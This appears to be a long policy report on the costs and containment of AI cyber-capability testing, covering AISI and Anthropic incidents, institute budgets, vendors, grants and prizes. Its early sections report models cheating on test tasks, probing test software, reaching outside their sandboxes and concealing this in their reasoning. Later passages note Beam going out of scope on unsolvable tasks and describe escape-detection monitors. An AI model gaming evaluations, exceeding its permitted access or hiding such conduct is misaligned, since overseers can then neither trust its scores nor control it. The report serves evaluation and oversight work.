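Anthropic's lower rate (three cases in 141,000 runs, against AISI's ten in 122) is also not evidence that its models behave better than AISI's results suggest. AISI gave every agent an internet connection, but most of Anthropic's runs probably had no usable one, so the models in those runs had no chance to misuse it.

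Testers can't count on the affected organisations to alert them, either. SC Media reports that two of the organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

### When a flag no longer proves the skill

A model can also spoil a test without harming anyone. AISI's July study covered five models on flag tasks with clear rules and an intended solution, and all five broke the rules in some runs without any prompting, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

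| Model | Share of runs with rule-breaking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and attributed much of the difference in cheating rates to how developers train their models. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some cases.

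A flag is good evidence of skill only if the model has to exploit the intended weakness to get it. Some models searched the internet for the solution, guessed it, or probed the test software for the answer. The marking program records a pass in each case because the string is correct. A model that breaks into the test software may have shown real hacking ability, but the tester could record it as a success in cryptography even though the model did none.

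Suppose a model recovers 70 flags in 100 runs, 12 of them by cheating. If it cheated only where it would otherwise have failed, its correct score is 58%. If it could have solved all 12 tasks without cheating, 70% is correct. The tester would have to close the shortcuts and run those tasks again to find out. AISI's cheating rates include failed attempts, so testers can't simply subtract them from a score.

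Cheating distorts scores most on the hardest tasks. If a model solves 2% of them legitimately and passes another 5% by cheating, most of its passes are false. Those few passes might persuade a developer that the model has crossed a threshold.

Testers have to check what the model did, including the commands it ran and the machines it contacted, because asking it about its conduct or reading its written reasoning can miss cheating. The Decoder reports that the models, when asked, described their conduct as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. Claude Opus 4.7 left no written reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and in 40% of Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised.

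### What a closed network leaves out

AISI gave its agents the internet because a capable human attacker would have it. Irregular, whose test environment was involved in Anthropic's incidents, also defends the practice. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls controlled internet access "at times critical for realistic evaluations", since real attackers rely on the internet, though it traces most of the problems it found to internet access controls. Irregular has a commercial interest, but its argument is sound, because a model that can't look up a program's documentation or download a standard tool may fail at something it could do in a real attack.

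Internet access may overstate a model's capability, because the model can look up the answer. Testing offline may understate it, although the Astra models still succeeded on Zero Energy with the internet off. When a weaker model fails offline, testers can check what it tried to fetch, supply it, and run the task again.

Schneier rejects the idea of avoiding these problems by not testing at all, because attackers will use the models anyway. The practical choice is between ways of limiting the connection:

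| Option | What the model can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline copies | Tools and documents that testers have stored inside the range | The testers may have left out something the model needs |
| Allow-list | A short list of approved outside sites | The model may misuse an approved site or attack the software that enforces the list |
| Live monitoring of an open connection | Nearly everything available to a real attacker | The monitor may react too late or stop a legitimate attempt |

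AISI opened the connection to download tools, and offline copies would have met that need. Such copies go out of date, but testers can record what models request and add it to the next version. Anthropic now requires its outside testers to use hardened sandboxes with no internet access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

An allow-list makes a test more realistic, but a list of websites alone would probably not have stopped the most serious conduct in AISI's test. That conduct took place on GitHub, a platform where developers share code, and a list of places to get tools would very likely include it. The controls would also have to let a model download a program but not open an account or submit code. AISI says it is building fine-grained network controls into its ranges.

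Models may break through filters of this kind, as OpenAI's models did when a proxy was their only route to outside software. When a test measures whether a model can discover unknown flaws, the model might also find them in the containment software. Anthropic tries to find such flaws first by having pre-release models attack its own sandboxes. It also wants outside testers to let the model look for flaws in a test environment, under close human supervision, before the real test begins.

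Anthropic has built a live monitoring classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much safer than reviewing the logs afterwards, but false alarms could end long tests early. If a run involves 1,000 actions and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, only about 37% of harmless runs will finish, assuming its errors are independent (0.999 to the power of 1,000). With one false alarm in 10,000 actions, about 90% will finish.

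Monitoring is easier on a closed network, where any outside traffic is suspicious. On the open internet, a monitor must distinguish permitted downloads from the start of an attack. The sensible default is therefore an offline range well-stocked with tools, with a few narrow exceptions and monitoring in case the barriers fail. AISI has moved in this direction, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test.

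The Australian guidance adds precautions that apply to all three options. Testers should work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. They should give it only short-lived login credentials that they can revoke quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. Siddik also recommends testing every route out of the environment before a run and deciding in advance who will pause the test and notify anyone affected. Testing the routes out could have caught the unintended connection in Anthropic's case, but at AISI it would only have confirmed what the testers already knew.

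### The pause and what containment costs

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October, with help from the NCSC, it had introduced tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests, and could resume "most evaluation activity", according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI described this as the first phase of the work, and there appears to be no public list of the tests that remained on hold. Some work on dangerous behaviour continued during the pause. On 28 September, AISI published results from simulations measuring how often GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on).

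About nine weeks passed between the discovery and the announcement. At AISI's February doubling rate, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows by more than a third in that time. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra during the pause. A government that depends on one institute for its riskiest tests can therefore lose track of what the most capable models can do just as a new one is released.

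None of the organisations involved appears to have published how much containment adds to the cost of a test. The closest figures come from Anthropic, which paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA. Those engineers are working on security across the company, so their number is of little use for estimating the cost of a contained evaluation.

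Human supervision could easily cost more than the model. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so twelve runs of that length would take about 511 hours. If one person could watch four runs at once and cost $100 an hour (both invented figures), supervision would cost about $12,800. At the median price of $429 per run, the model would cost about $5,100. Automatic monitoring would reduce the cost of supervision, but somebody would still have to build it and respond to its alarms.

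Record-keeping is another cost. SC Media's commentary argues that buyers of AI tests should have a right to learn later whether a faulty configuration affected their runs. Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to a single issue in one test scenario, which shows that one supplier's mistake can affect several developers at once. To honour such a right, a tester would have to record the exact set-up of every run and keep the records for months.

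Much of this spending is the same whether a tester runs ten evaluations a year or a thousand, which puts small research groups at a disadvantage. They could share a secure environment, although a fault in it would then affect all of them. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Money for containment is therefore most useful before a model arrives, because a tester who starts building a secure environment on the first day may have no time left to use it.

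## Government funding: the American and British testing institutes

Governments can afford secure test environments, which few small research groups can pay for alone. The United States and Britain each fund an institute that tests AI models. The British institute has about eight times the budget of the American one, even though most leading developers are American.

### The American centre and its new name

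The US centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the centre, by then called CAISI, a new mandate focused on national security and foreign AI. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This latest change probably follows from Executive Order 14434. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the order told the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Under the Marine Corps' guidance on the order, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one.

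The centre has a new name but a similar role. It is still part of the Commerce Department and still evaluates advanced models. Most of its tasks come from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommends them but does not legally require them. These tasks cover biological risks, foreign models and technical standards as well as cyber tests.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, counts about $15 million for fiscal year 2026 because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so the centre has probably had less money since fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.

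### What $84 million would pay for

In 2026 IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the Action Plan. A "limited" centre, costing $26 million a year, would write baseline standards and run a core set of tests, including cyber tests, on new American and foreign models. A fully equipped centre would cost $84 million and could do everything in the plan. IFP based these estimates on conversations with people at leading evaluation organisations and on staffing levels at bodies such as AISI.

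The $84 million covers all of the centre's work, so cyber tests would get only part of it:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2m |
| *The four workstreams together* | *$52.0m* |
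| Support staff (the amount needed to reach the total) | $12.7m |
| Overhead, 10% of staff costs | $6.5m |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs plus overhead | $7.1m |
| Computing, 8% of staff costs plus overhead | $5.7m |
| **Total** | **$84.0m** |

As a formula, this is:

total = (workstreams + support staff) × 1.10 × 1.18

IFP's $84 million figure is slightly higher than its own staffing ratios imply. It assumes one support post for every six to ten technical posts, which would give a total of $74 million to $79 million. Reaching $84 million would take about one support post for every four technical posts. IFP also describes the figure as both "at least" and "up to" $84 million, so it is best read as a rounded estimate. Even if it is $5 million or $10 million too high, it is still far more than the $10 million the centre has in all.

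Staff are by far the largest cost. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical post, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. Overhead, contracts and computing bring the total to about $456,000 per employee. At that rate, $84 million pays for about 184 people, $26 million for 57, and the current $10 million for 22.

Computing costs little by comparison, at least for cyber. One attempt by GPT-5.5 at every ExploitGym task cost about $31,000, so $5.7 million would pay for more than 180 such rounds. Testing also needs staff to find the scaffold that brings out a model's full ability and to read long transcripts. IFP includes this work in its third workstream. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which suggests that the centre should not economise on this work.

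IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's total budget. That figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because a test costs about as much to build for a large country as for a small one.

### If tests keep wearing out

IFP expects most of the spending on building tests to come early. It argues that finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the centre could hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work, such as running the tests.

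Cyber tests have a much worse record than that. By May 2026, AISI's fixed suite could no longer measure the best models' time horizons. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench less than four months after its publication, and Zero Energy, which took five months to build, was beaten the first time it was used. CyberGym lasted longer, but models' scores rose from about a fifth of its tasks in 2025 to near its practical limit in 2026.

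The assumption may be sounder for the centre's other work. A test for hidden backdoors in foreign models, for instance, doesn't become too easy just because the models get better at hacking. The centre can also still use a saturated cyber suite on weaker models, including many Chinese ones. But open-weight models are only four to seven months behind closed ones, so this adds only months to a suite's life.

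The cost of a test depends heavily on how long it lasts:

yearly cost = cost to build ÷ useful life in years

A suite that costs $6 million to build and lasts six years costs $1 million a year. If it lasts eight months, keeping an equivalent suite in service costs $9 million a year.

IFP's budget would change in a similar way, though less sharply. The $24.6 million for evaluations and standards comes to about $32 million with overhead, contracts and computing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three-quarters of this workforce could move to other tasks after two years. From the third year, the centre would have $24 million a year in staff and resources to redeploy. If the tests kept wearing out, those staff would have to keep building new ones, and the centre would need about $108 million a year to do the same amount of other work. Over five years, it would need $492 million instead of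 $420 million, or 17% more.

That is close to a worst case, since it treats every test and standard as if it aged like a cyber test. If cyber made up a third of the building work, the extra cost would be about $8 million a year. The centre could reduce that further by generating some tasks automatically, as RangeFactory does, or by building them from newly disclosed flaws.

A permanent team of ten people building cyber tests would cost about $4.6 million a year at IFP's rates. That is about 5% of a fully equipped centre's budget, but almost half of the centre's current budget. The centre could hardly afford such a team now without neglecting its other duties, so IFP's case for more money is stronger than its assumption about long-lived tests would suggest.

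### Where the money could come from

IFP lists several ways to close the gap:

| Channel | Who decides | Possible amount | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appropriation | Congress | $27 million requested for fiscal year 2027 | Slow to follow changes in AI |
| NIST foundation | Congress creates it; companies and philanthropies give to it | Depends on donors | Can't replace core funding |
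| NIST's main research account | NIST's leadership | Part of about $770 million in flexible money | Other NIST work loses out |
| Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund | Commerce leadership | Typically tens of millions of dollars a year | Suits one-time spending |
| Work for other agencies, and staff on loan | The agencies involved | Small | Not enough even for the limited centre |

The simplest option is a larger appropriation. The president's request for fiscal year 2027 consists of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion, to pay for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. The $27 million total is close to the figure for IFP's limited centre. But officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models that went well beyond AISI's forecasts.

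Congress doesn't have to fund what the administration requests. On 8 November, more than five weeks into the fiscal year, ABC News still gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, which suggests that the expansion had not reached it by then. IFP wants the administration to propose the full $84 million in its next request, for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. At AISI's February doubling rate, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows almost sixfold in a year, so a budget can be badly out of date before anyone spends it.

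Transfers within the Commerce Department would be faster. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and its leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that portion. IFP thinks some of the money could come from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, whose AI work already overlaps with the centre's, but the laboratory would presumably object.

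The Non-Recurring Expenses Fund could pay for a secure test environment, which the centre would build once and then maintain. It is a poor way to pay for new cyber tasks if the centre has to replace them every year, because the salaries of the people who build them recur.

The EPIC Act, a bill its sponsors introduced in the last Congress and again in the current one, would create the proposed foundation. The nonprofit would accept money from companies, philanthropies and other partners. It could run fellowships to attract researchers, or joint projects with industry, that NIST is not well suited to run itself. IFP thinks the centre would still need appropriations for its core work, and that the bill's passage is uncertain.

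This channel also has the clearest conflict of interest, because the donors could include developers whose models the centre tests. If the centre came to depend on fellows funded by a company, its leaders might hesitate to publish something that embarrassed that company, even though the funding would not buy a particular result. Capping each developer's donations and banning donations earmarked for particular tests would reduce the problem.

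### Voluntary testing in the United States

Even a well-funded centre needs models to test. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements allow government evaluators to test models before and after release. They also support testing in classified environments, with evaluators drawn from other agencies through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

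CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. For cyber tests, that access probably matters more than the number of evaluations.

The May agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the two sides had renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. A change in political priorities can therefore affect both the centre's budget and the terms on which it gets models.

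On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its deadline and was discussing the next steps by 4 August. The framework is meant to measure offensive capability before a model's general release, and CNA says the centre plays a part in it. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could decline the test, delay it, or supply the model too late for a thorough one.

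ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency can buy a finished car and crash it without the maker's help, but AI testers can buy access to a model only after its public release and with its safeguards on. The most useful tests take place before release and with safeguards off, and for a closed model, both conditions require the developer's cooperation.

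### Britain's budget

AISI also originally had "safety" in its name. Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name, announced in February 2025, better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including cyberattacks. That June, the government gave AISI £240 million in its Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

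ABC News' comparison with the American centre implies that AISI has about $80 million a year, which is close to what IFP thinks a fully equipped American centre would need. At about $1.33 to the pound, AISI's budget is roughly £60 million a year, so the £240 million would last around four years.

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the money is for understanding AI capabilities and risks by testing new systems, doing research and developing technical standards. It is not reserved for cyber. The Budget on 28 October confirmed the sum, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

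The Treasury's announcement doesn't say how many years the £120 million covers, although the Treasury did say that another body, the AI Economics Institute, would receive its extra £23 million over three years. If AISI now has £60 million a year, spending the new money in one year would triple its budget for that year. Spreading it over three years would raise the annual budget by two-thirds, and over four years by half.

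techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked the government for more AISI funding. In techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), it calls the institute one of Britain's most credible contributions to international work on AI. ABC News reports that OpenAI likewise asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may seem odd for an industry to lobby on behalf of the bodies that test it. But a respected public tester can vouch for a company's claims about its models, and while testing remains voluntary, the company gives up little in return.

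The same Budget also provides £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will use AI to look for weaknesses in national infrastructure, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit could produce the evidence about real incidents that testers lack. It will also need people who understand both AI agents and network security, and AISI is already trying to hire them.

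### Money without access

AISI also relies on voluntary agreements, and in autumn 2026 it was unclear whether they would hold. The Indian Express cited press reports from September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. In a letter published the same month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

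On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) credits this to work with developers and the US government. But the announcement did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, and Narayan said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. He also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

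In November, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, a major new OpenAI model, within about two months of the reported White House request. This is good evidence that the request did not shut British testers out for long, at least at OpenAI. It doesn't show that they would keep their access in a more serious dispute between the two governments.

The new £120 million can't remove that risk. If developers stopped sharing unreleased models, AISI could still test open-weight ones without anyone's permission. But open-weight models trail closed ones, so British officials would have to wait months to test a new level of capability without safeguards, and attackers could download the same models at about the same time.

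AISI could also buy access to closed models after their release, but it would have to work around their safeguards. A failed attack might then mean either that the model lacked the skill or that it refused to use it. More money would help by letting AISI spend longer trying to bypass the safeguards, but AISI would still learn less than it does now, and learn it later.

Some politicians want testing to be compulsory. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach, noting that AISI's pre-release work had not stopped the Grok model from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. Her example mainly shows the limits of AISI's powers, because the institute can find a problem before release but, under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides what to do about it.

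A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would work best for models that a developer badly wants to sell there. It would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September, when no organisation outside the United States had it. If a British law conflicted with an American request, a developer would probably follow the request. The US government could impose a testing requirement much more effectively, because most of the developers are under its jurisdiction.

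### What governments can do that companies can't

Public money pays for testers who don't sell the models they test. OpenAI judged for itself whether Astra was Critical, whereas AISI has no product that would benefit from a reassuring result. AISI has also published findings that reflect badly on itself, including its account of the July incident and its failed forecast for Zero Energy.

A public tester isn't fully independent of developers while it needs their permission to test their models. If AISI published a harsh assessment of a model, its developer might supply the next one later or with more conditions. A larger budget wouldn't change that, but a legal right of access would.

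Classified knowledge is the other main advantage. Intelligence agencies know things about state-backed attackers that no company's threat reports contain, and officials know how the most sensitive networks work. A government tester can use this knowledge to choose realistic targets and methods. For example, IFP suggests testing whether AI systems already installed on the government's most secure networks have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, which a private firm could not do without access to those networks. But outsiders can't check a classified test, so they have to trust the agency that ran it.

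IFP also argues that developers keep much of what they know secret because of competition, and that policymakers get infrequent and heavily simplified briefings. Its main example is that CISA, the agency responsible for defending America's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after the model's release. Meanwhile, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank chiefs.

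This shows that the government was badly prepared, but more tests alone would not have solved the problem. AISI published its assessment of Mythos Preview in April, so a good public test already existed. CISA needed the model itself, or at least someone to turn the test results into advice for power companies and hospitals. IFP's fourth workstream includes some of that work, which is a reason not to cut the workstream to build more tests.

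### Hiring, politics and duplication

A government can approve funding much faster than an institute can hire staff. IFP assumes a standard salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary civil-service scale in Washington, and says senior researchers would have to earn more under special pay rules. At IFP's rates, increasing the centre's funding from $10 million to $84 million means growing from about 22 people to 184. If the centre gained five people a month after departures, a rate assumed here for illustration, this would take almost three years.

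Contractors could fill some of the gap. SpecterOps designed and built AISI's ranges, and IFP's budget sets aside about $7 million a year for contracts and grants. But the centre would still need enough of its own experts to judge the contractors' work, as the misconfigured router in Zero Energy showed.

Political direction is the more serious objection in the American case. The director the centre hired in April 2026 was gone within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

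The White House has meanwhile taken a closer interest in the centre. In October CNA, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials said in an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News in November, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

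Some people think this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Their case is stronger because the centre has stopped publishing its work. It published its assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI on 23 July, and by August members of Congress were asking why its reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped.

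A funder who cares about public knowledge should make publication a condition of further funding. Congress could require the centre to publish at least a summary of every cyber evaluation within a fixed time, leaving out details that would help attackers. Without such a rule, $84 million could pay for excellent tests that nobody outside the government hears about. Officials might still use them well, but independent researchers could not check the results or compare them with developers' own claims.

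British ministers have similar powers over AISI, which is part of a government department, and they used them in 2025 to change its name and emphasis. They have so far let it publish a good deal, but a future minister could end this practice as suddenly as publication ended in Washington.

The remaining objection is that governments duplicate what companies already do. Developers test their own models, firms such as Irregular test them again, and AISI and the American centre may then run similar tasks. IFP partly agrees. It thinks industry already excels at measuring general capabilities, so it would assign few of the centre's staff to that work, but it still wants the centre to check some of the results.

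Repeating a test is worthwhile when the first tester had a reason to be lenient or may have missed something, but building a similar test from scratch is usually a waste. The two institutes' use of ExploitBench to assess Kimi K3 was a sensible compromise. Borrowing such tests frees their own staff to build ranges that draw on classified knowledge or include active defenders. The American centre, with funding for about 22 people and many duties besides cyber, has little choice but to borrow tests where it can.

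## Developers, philanthropies, prizes and required audits as sources of money

Public institutes can borrow a test only if someone else has paid to build it. Much of the money comes from developers who buy tests for their own models, and some comes from grants and prizes. Audits required by law or promised by companies may become another source.

### One private suite, several customers

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, sells cyber tests to AI developers. It supplied the 50 unpublished puzzles in Google DeepMind's 2025 study of attack bottlenecks and, in 2026, 50 tasks for testing Beam, an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 40 of those tasks test single skills, and the other 10, from CyScenarioBench, require a long attack. Beam could use up to 1,000 commands per task and passed only if it submitted the exact flag.

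| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved by Beam | Solved by the models Reflection compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 | Most solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | About half | Roughly half to two-thirds |
| Hard | 14 | Second-highest number | 1 to 6 |
| Expert | 1 | 0 | One model solved it |

Selling the same suite to several developers spreads its cost. In an invented example, a suite costs $3 million to build and $50,000 to run on one model. A developer that built it alone would pay $3.05 million, while six developers buying it from a vendor could each pay $550,000 plus a share of the vendor's profit.

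A vendor can also keep selling tasks that have become too easy for the best models, while a developer that tests only its own newest model would have no further use for tasks that model always passes. Astra passed all of Irregular's short tasks on simulated network attacks, so OpenAI can learn little more from them. Beam's average success rates on Irregular's single-skill tasks ranged from 43% to 60%, depending on the category, so tasks of that kind still measure it well.

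The vendor has a strong reason to keep the tasks secret, because a leak would make them less valuable to every customer. Reflection goes too far in saying that Irregular's secrecy rules out memorisation as an explanation for a strong score, because a developer can have access to tasks that are hidden from the public. Reflection ran the 50 tasks on its own scaffold, so it had to keep them, and the records of every attempt, out of its training data. Each further customer that runs the tasks itself could also leak them. If six customers each had a 3% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17%. The vendor can reduce this risk by running the tests itself.

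Secrecy also makes the results hard to check. Reflection calls Beam reliable at routine exploitation, but Beam failed five of the 14 easy tasks, while most of the other models solved nearly all of them. On the hard tasks, Beam did better than nearly all the other models. The cause could be chance, wrongly rated tasks, or Reflection's scaffold, which the company had not tuned for cyber. Only Irregular and its customers can read the tasks and transcripts to investigate, whereas anyone can read those of ExploitBench.

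Buying from the same vendor doesn't make two developers' scores comparable, either. DeepMind gave its model 30 commands per puzzle, while Reflection allowed 1,000.

### Paying the examiner

Irregular also conducted a separate outside evaluation of Beam, using private challenges. Beam completed no CyScenarioBench scenario, and Irregular concluded that the model could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks but did not materially change the threat. Reflection cites this evaluation to support its own rating of the cyber risk as "Limited".

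The second evaluation is a useful check on whether Reflection ran its tests properly, but a weaker check on the tests themselves, because the same firm wrote both sets. It may also have included few long scenarios. If there were ten, as in Reflection's own suite, a model that could complete 26% of such scenarios would still fail all ten about one time in 20.

The customer makes the other important choices. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers choose their assessments partly according to the resources they have. Reflection also wrote the standard for its rating. To be rated Limited, a model must, among other things, not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Under that rule, open-weight models could become much more dangerous over several years while each release was still rated Limited, as long as each added little to the threat from similar models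 already available.

The obvious objection is that an evaluator who wants another contract will be lenient. Reflection's report partly answers this by stressing that the grading is objective, since a program rather than a person checks the flag. But an evaluator could still be lenient in choosing the tasks, setting limits on the model or wording the conclusion.

Unflattering results are better evidence of independence. Reflection hired another firm, Gray Swan, and published its finding that Beam went outside the permitted scope in four of five attempts at a hacking task it couldn't complete otherwise. When the task was solvable within the rules, Beam stayed in scope all five times. Five attempts are very few, but the finding is awkward for a company releasing an open model.

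Irregular can point to its report on Astra, which found no success against fully hardened targets although OpenAI had rated the model Critical. The firm was evidently willing to publish a finding that fitted badly with its customer's rating. But the finding made the model look less dangerous, so it would have done OpenAI little harm. Publicly rating a model as more dangerous than its developer did would be a harder test of an examiner's independence. Even a good record of published findings can't show what an examiner left out, so a buyer who wants to be believed should give up the right to approve the examiner's report.

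### Grants from an industry fund

Grants let researchers build tests without selling them to developers. The AI Safety Fund, set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million, is a small example. Its backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and two family foundations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has called for proposals to build harder capability tests.

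The fund's second round gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, whom it chose from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists three cyber projects among them:

- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cyber risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.
- Nemesys Insights, a research firm, is building a benchmark for industrial control systems and running an uplift study.
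- Morgan State University is comparing how people perform cyber operations with and without AI tools.

The Forum doesn't give the size of each grant, but the average is about $455,000. That would pay for one employee for a year at the rates IFP used for the American testing centre. One good researcher could build a benchmark from public software flaws in that time, but the same sum would cover only a small part of the cost of a range like Zero Energy.

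A one-off grant suits building a test, because the work has an end and leaves something the funder can inspect. Maintaining the test has neither advantage. Somebody has to test each new model, repair faulty tasks and replace those that have leaked or become too easy. If each new model cost as much to run as GPT-5.5 did on ExploitGym, testing ten of them would use up two-thirds of an average grant before anyone had written a new task. The researcher may also have moved to another project by then, and a university gets little credit for maintaining an old benchmark.

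Applying for a new grant whenever a test becomes too easy would take too long. The fund's cybersecurity call closed on 20 January 2025, according to the listing site fundsforNGOs, and the Forum announced the grantees on 11 December. Some grantees may have received their money earlier. But at AISI's February doubling rate, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows almost fivefold between those dates. A test proposed in January to challenge the best models at the time could well have been too easy by the time it was finished.

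A funder could instead hold back part of each grant and release it when the test needs work, for example when a model first passes 70% of the tasks. The researcher would then have money for harder tasks without writing a new proposal, and the funder would pay nothing more for a test that lasted. Someone other than the researcher should measure the scores, because the researcher would have an incentive to report too early that models had reached the threshold.

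The fund has become less independent of the industry. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, originally administered it. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, whose members include the four developers that helped pay for the fund, took over. Pooling the money still prevents any one company from steering a grant towards a test that suits its own model. But the companies also share interests, and their trade body has little reason to pay for a study of whether its members' danger thresholds are too lax. The Forum says it will spend what remains on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

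Grant recipients may depend on developers in other ways, too. Nemesys also worked for Reflection, writing the marking scheme for a study of Beam's biological risks. That is not evidence of bias in its benchmark, but few firms can do this work, and many will need developers as customers once a grant runs out.

### A prize for finding and fixing flaws

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) paid for results. Between 2023 and 2025, teams built AI systems designed to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

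The organisers took real programs, giving priority to those important for infrastructure and health care, and planted flaws in them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the organisers wrote most of these flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones so that the tasks were realistic but the answers could not be in any AI model's training data. The final had 48 scored tasks with 63 planted flaws. In 32 of the tasks, a system examined a recent change to a program, and in the other 16 it had to search the whole program. Eight tasks had no planted flaw, so a system could score points on them only by finding a flaw already in the program.

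A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to six for a repair that left the program working, and none for taking control of a program. Points fell by as much as half over time, and a high share of wrong submissions reduced a team's total. DARPA could therefore use the scoring rules to steer two years of work toward repair.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
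| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |

The teams patched 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. DARPA also reported 18 real flaws in the final, but Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

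### What the prize money bought

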